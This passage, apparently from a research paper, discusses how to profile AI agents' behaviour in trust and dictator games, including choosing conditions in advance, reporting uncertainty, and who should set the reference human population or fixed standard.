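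Each condition added to a profile needs its own replies, equivalent prompts and human data, and having more results makes it easier for a developer to quote only a flattering one. Researchers should therefore choose a few conditions before testing, such as playing with a stranger, a member of an arbitrary group and a member of a natural group, each at low and high stakes. For each condition, they would report the agent's average with its margin of error, the range across equivalent prompts, and the results of each human population by name, so that readers could make the comparison that matters to them.

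A fixed standard needs no reference population. If the rule is that an agent may send at most 5 points more to members of an arbitrary group than to others, agent P fails in every country. But someone still has to write the rule, and the game still has to be a valid measure, since an agent might pass in the game and fail at work.

Statistics alone cannot settle which population should be the standard. For a simulation, it is the population under study. The choice is harder for an agent that handles money, and neither its owner, the people it deals with, nor its developer should make that choice alone. The owner may want the agent to return as little as the law allows, the people it deals with will want it to return as much as possible, and the developer could choose the population that its model happens to resemble.

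Surveys can at least show what people in each place consider acceptable. Niszczota and Antoniou did this for language models in dictator and ultimatum games, and suggest the trust game as a next step. If people in every country surveyed agreed that a responder should return at least what the sender gave up, that rule would be a good candidate for a universal minimum. They would probably agree much less about how far an agent should favour its owner's friends. A regulator or a customer could set a local rule on that question, and a published profile would show which agents comply with it. Whoever sets the standard should do so before seeing the scores.
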